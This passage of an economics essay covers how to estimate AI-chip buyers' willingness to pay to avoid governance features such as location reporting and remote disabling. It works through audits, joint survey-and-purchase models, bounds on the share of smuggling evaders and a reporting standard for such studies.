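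Auditors who visit only some buyers should choose them at random, because choosing by suspicion can make a worthless test look good. Suppose that 10 per cent of buyers in both groups have broken the rules, and that auditors visit all 20 high-scoring buyers but only 18 of the others. They will find about two violators in each group. An analyst who counts every unvisited buyer as innocent will report rates of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from whom the auditors chose to visit.

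Prosecutions are worse evidence than audits because they are rare, can take years, and probably catch careless smugglers more often than the careful ones who would have given the same answers as a drug company. A conviction is good evidence that a buyer broke the rules, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a buyer followed them. Some buyers also break rules by accident, and others pay for an ungoverned chip so that they can divert it later but never do.

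Linking survey answers to enforcement records could also scare off the respondents whose answers the link is meant to check. An independent body could match the two sets of records and release only group totals, if respondents had agreed beforehand. Those who agree are likely to be more law-abiding than those who refuse, so the researcher should also ask the auditors for the overall violation rate among those who refuse.

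Audits can confirm only the evasion part of the estimates. An inspector can count missing chips but cannot observe whether a compliant buyer feared a competitor or a foreign government. The best check on those two motives is what buyers do when a manufacturer changes the product. If a country-only version goes on sale and the drug companies switch to it while the ministries still refuse to buy without control of the key, their orders will confirm what their survey answers predicted.

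## Combining the estimates into a forecast of who switches

Surveys, prices and tenders measure different things, so the average of their results does not describe any buyer. In the invented examples so far, a survey put the WTP to avoid location reporting at 4 per cent, a price gap suggested about 8 per cent and a ministry's scoring rule implied 20 per cent, for an average of about 11 per cent. The 4 per cent is a mean across officers, the 8 per cent is what the marginal buyer would pay, and the 20 per cent is one ministry's limit for a different feature.

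It is better to treat each result as a fact about the same distribution of willingness to pay (WTP). If ungoverned chips cost 8 per cent more and make up a fifth of sales, a survey of the same market, weighted by purchases, should show about a fifth of purchases coming from buyers who would pay more than 8 per cent extra to avoid governance features. If the survey shows half, either respondents overstated their aversion or the sample does not represent the market's buyers. Dealers' quotes from Shenzhen should be left out of this calculation because they do not compare a governed chip with an ungoverned one.

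### Estimating stated and real choices together

Transport economists worked out how to combine the two kinds of choice because they had to forecast demand for services that did not exist yet. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990) proposed fitting one model to what travellers did and what they said they would do, while allowing for bias and random error in their answers. For chips, the model would have two equations:

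Real orders: V = a_R + b_P × price + b_L × location reporting + b_D × remote disabling

Survey answers: V = μ × (a_S + b_P × price + b_L × location reporting + b_D × remote disabling)

The coefficients b_P, b_L and b_D are the same for surveys and purchases, which means that buyers make the same trade-offs in each. The constants a_R and a_S differ because buying anything is easier in a survey. The scale parameter, μ, allows survey answers and orders to have different amounts of noise. If survey answers are less consistent, μ is below 1 and all the survey coefficients shrink by the same factor.

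Suppose μ is 0.5. The earlier survey coefficients of −0.08 for price and −0.32 for location reporting correspond to −0.16 and −0.64 in real orders. The WTP is still 4 per cent, but the predicted share of officers who would pay 10 per cent more for an ungoverned chip falls from 38 to 28 per cent. The scale parameter therefore affects the switching forecast, although it can't correct an overstated WTP.

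Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the method to a Japanese rail corridor in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. The operator wanted to know how many bus and car passengers would switch to rail if it put better carriages on more trains. Data on existing trips couldn't show this, since the few trains with better carriages cost no more and were always full. The researchers asked bus and car passengers to rank rail, bus and car under several scenarios, including more of the better trains. They estimated the shared coefficients from both sources but used the real-trip equation for the forecast, adding only the value of better carriages estimated from the survey. Rail's predicted share rose from 73.5 to 77.4 per cent. The constants from real trips guarantee that the model matches the observed shares almost exactly when service is unchanged,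 so that match doesn't test the model.

The study also shows that joint estimation can give a different result from averaging the separate estimates. The estimated value of an hour of business travel time was about $10 from real trips, $3 from the survey and $4 from the joint model. All three estimates were imprecise, because the coefficient on business travel time was not statistically significant in any model.

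#### Testing whether the sources agree

The analyst can test the shared coefficients by fitting each source separately and then both together. Each fit has a log-likelihood, L, which is higher when the model makes the observed choices more probable. Forcing the sources to share coefficients always lowers the total somewhat, and the test statistic is

2 × (L_orders + L_survey − L_joint)

Morikawa and colleagues did not report this test, but the statistic from their log-likelihoods is 2 × (−149.25 − 271.18 + 427.59) = 14.3. With four shared coefficients and one scale parameter, the test has three degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value above 7.8 only one time in 20. The travellers' trade-offs therefore seem to have differed between the survey and real life. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 14.3 suggests, because each traveller answered several survey questions and the test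 treats the answers as independent.

When the test fails, the analyst should find out which coefficient is responsible before abandoning the joint model. For chips, the coefficients on governance features are the most likely cause. Suppose the survey and order data agree on price, speed and delivery, but the WTP to avoid location reporting is 6 per cent in the survey and 4 per cent in orders. The forecast should use the 4 per cent. If no manufacturer has yet sold a chip with remote disabling, orders contain no evidence about the WTP to avoid it. The analyst could assume that officers overstated this WTP by half too, which would reduce a survey figure of 15 per cent to 10 per cent, but should report this as an assumption.

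Differences in scale can also look like differences in taste. Davis, Burton and Kragt relay a warning that a model may fail to separate the two even when it allows for both. This problem could affect a comparison of ministries with cloud companies, so the analyst should check that any difference in their WTP remains when each group has its own scale.

To forecast who switches, the joint model should be a mixed logit, which lets coefficients vary between buyers. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999) combined Californian households' real car choices with their stated choices among petrol, electric, methanol and natural-gas vehicles. Mixed logit fitted the data far better than ordinary logit. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) still uses the 1990 method, for a survey that included electric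 scooters and bikes, and tests the joint models only on actual trips. A chip study should likewise hold back some real orders and test its model only on those.

### From a distribution to a forecast

Suppose a market has 1,000 buyers of equal size. Fifty are evaders who would pay up to 100 per cent extra for an ungoverned chip. Another 200 are lawful buyers who would pay up to 15 per cent extra for privacy or sovereignty, and the remaining 750 would pay nothing. The mean WTP is

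(50 × 100 + 200 × 15 + 750 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 8 per cent

A second market also has a mean of 8 per cent, because every buyer in it would pay exactly that.

| Extra cost of an ungoverned chip | Switchers in the mixed market | Evaders among them | Switchers if everyone would pay 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 20% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 250 | 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 50 | 100% | 0 |

The mean alone does not distinguish these markets. In the mixed market, raising the extra cost from 10 to 30 per cent brings all 200 lawful buyers back to the seller but none of the evaders. An order for an ungoverned chip then becomes a strong warning sign of evasion.

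If each buyer wants one chip and dealers have only 100 ungoverned ones, the premium settles at 15 per cent. Evaders buy 50 and lawful buyers the other 50, so half of the switchers are evaders.

Small errors matter most when a large group's WTP is close to the price. If the 200 lawful buyers would actually pay only 9 per cent, then 50 buyers switch instead of 250 at a 10 per cent premium. Hypothetical bias could easily cause an error of that size, so the analyst should run the forecast across the range of corrected estimates and report how the number of switchers changes.

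### Weighting by chips

Now suppose each buyer orders 100 chips, except for one that orders 100,000. At a 10 per cent premium, 250 buyers still switch, of whom 50 are evaders, but the number of chips affected depends on which group the large buyer belongs to.

| Large buyer | Share of chips that switch | Evaders' share of those chips | Mean WTP, weighted by chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all buyers equal) | 25% | 20% | 8% |
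| Would pay nothing | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| Would pay 15% for privacy or sovereignty | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| Would pay 100% to evade | 62% | 84% | 54% |

A random sample of 200 buyers would miss the large buyer four times out of five. Without that buyer, the sample's estimates would look like the first row, whichever row was true.

The real market is almost this concentrated. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 per cent, of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* reports that three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of its financial year. A direct customer may be a server maker buying for others, so these shares do not show who uses the chips.

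A forecast for Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement should exclude hyperscalers, however many chips they buy, because the requirement does not cover them. A rule covering all exported chips would apply to their foreign data centres, and the forecast might then depend on a handful of interviews.

### Bounds on the share of evaders

The mixed market was easy to analyse because every buyer's motive was known. A real analyst might have order records showing that 250 of the 1,000 buyers switched, and an anonymous survey suggesting that 50 of the 1,000 are evaders, with no way to link the two. All 50 evaders may have switched, or none of them, so evaders could make up anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of the switchers.

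If E of N buyers are evaders and S buyers switch, the number of evaders who switch is at least E + S − N (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of E and S. More data can narrow these bounds without any assumption about behaviour. Suppose both sources identify resellers. Of 80 resellers, 70 switched and 40 are evaders, so at least 40 + 70 − 80 = 30 evaders must have switched. Among the other 920 buyers, 180 switched and 10 are evaders, so between 0 and 10 more evaders switched.

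| What the analyst adds | Evaders among the 250 switchers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–50 | 0–20% |
| Separate totals for resellers and others | 30–50 | 12–20% |
| Evaders are at least as likely to switch as lawful buyers of the same kind | 37–50 | 15–20% |
| Every evader switches | 50 | 20% |

The separate totals require only a better questionnaire, but the last two rows also require an assumption about how likely evaders are to switch. Evaders are plausibly at least as likely to switch as lawful buyers, but a smuggler who thinks that ordering an ungoverned chip will attract attention might stay with a governed one. Assuming that every evader switches gives an exact answer, but this assumption is the hardest to defend.

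All these ranges take the figure of 50 evaders as exact. Even if all 1,000 buyers answered by the die-rolling method described earlier and followed its rules, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 13 to 87 evaders. With 87 evaders, the upper limit in the first row would be 35 per cent. If some buyers answered dishonestly, the true share could be higher still.

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences*, derive bounds for the more general problem of predicting real choices when the survey answers come from different people than the observed choices. In a simulated example, they estimate the share of people who would retire if everyone were in a particular state of health. The true share was about 0.72. Using data on real choices alone, they bound it between 0.29 and 0.79. Adding survey answers, with gender recorded in both sources, narrows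 the range to between 0.41 and 0.74.

Two further restrictions together reduced it to 0.64–0.72. One was that people who stated a higher chance of retiring were also substantially more likely to retire. The other, which was more informative, used a characteristic that is related to people's underlying preferences but has no effect of its own on the decision. Such a characteristic would be hard to find for a chip study. A buyer's country, for instance, may be related to the buyer's motives but also affects which chips the buyer can get.

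The method relies on different kinds of people giving different answers, even if they all exaggerate. If a smuggler gives the same answers as a drug company, the survey cannot distinguish them. Méango and colleagues prove that the bounds then usually widen to what real choices alone would give, even when the analyst can link each person's answers to that person's choices. Only further assumptions, or a group of respondents who all made the same choice, can narrow the bounds, so a larger survey would not help.

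### What one refusal reveals

An official may want to know whether a particular buyer who refuses a governed chip is an evader. Bayes' rule gives the probability:

P(evader | refuses) = P(refuses | evader) × P(evader) ÷ P(refuses)

In the mixed market, 5 per cent of buyers are evaders. At a 10 per cent premium, all the evaders refuse, and 25 per cent of all buyers refuse. The probability that a buyer who refuses is an evader is therefore 1 × 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 20 per cent. This is four times the share of evaders among all buyers, but four out of five refusers are not evaders.

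The answer depends heavily on what share of buyers are evaders. If lawful buyers still refuse at the same rate (200 of 950, or 21 per cent) but only 1 per cent of all buyers are evaders, a buyer who refuses has a 4.6 per cent chance of being an evader. If 20 per cent are evaders, the chance is 54 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for the real share. It can't be worked out from the estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips, because a few large smugglers or many small ones could account for that total.

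Where they can, officials should use the share of refusers who are evaders in the buyer's own group. If all the evaders refused, they made up 40 of the 70 refusals among the resellers above, or 57 per cent, and 10 of the 180 among other buyers, or under 6 per cent. A refusal is therefore a good reason to check a reseller's shipping records, but it gives officials little reason to suspect a hospital.

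Refusal is stronger evidence of evasion when the premium is higher. At a premium of 30 per cent, only evaders refuse in the example, so the probability that a refuser is an evader is 100 per cent. If 1 per cent of lawful buyers refused too, that probability would fall to 84 per cent. If it were also true that only 1 per cent of all buyers were evaders, it would be about 50 per cent.

A buyer who accepts a governed chip could still be an evader. If 20 of the 50 evaders bought governed chips as cover, they would make up 2.6 per cent of the 770 buyers who accepted. The probability that a refuser is an evader would then fall from 20 to 13 per cent.

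### A reporting standard

Readers can judge a study of WTP by whether it reports the following.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The exact feature, who receives data or control, what else differs between the chips, and which chip the buyer starts with |
| Unit | Dollars per chip, with the chip's price, working life, hours of use and order size |
| Population | Which buyers the policy covers, how many declined to take part, and what share of chips the respondents buy |
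| Price date | The week of each price, and whether it was a sale, a contract or a quote |
| Distribution | The share of buyers, and of chips, above several premiums such as 5, 10 and 30 per cent |
| Motive assumptions | The range of evasion shares before and after each assumption |
| Funding | Who paid for the study, who could change it, and what respondents knew about its purpose |
| Registered prediction | A dated public forecast, made before the rule takes effect, and the results that would count against it |

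A reader with little time should first look for the distribution of what buyers would pay to avoid the features. Without it, nobody can use the study to predict how many buyers will switch.

Registering the prediction matters because an analyst who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a correction or a weighting that would have predicted it. A prediction can still be registered for the Fleet Intelligence requirement, since NVIDIA announced it without a start date. A researcher might survey 20 foreign neoclouds and predict that a quarter of them will move at least a tenth of their orders to another manufacturer within a year of enforcement. If the forecast is right and the neoclouds decide independently, the number that switch would usually be between 2 and 9. A result of 0 or 1 would count against the forecast and in favour of a rival prediction that nobody will switch.

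The researcher should also predict the difference from American neoclouds, using a baseline from before the announcement, as in the event study of rents. Sellers who expect governance features to drive customers away could register their own forecasts, including how many customers they will lose and to which suppliers.
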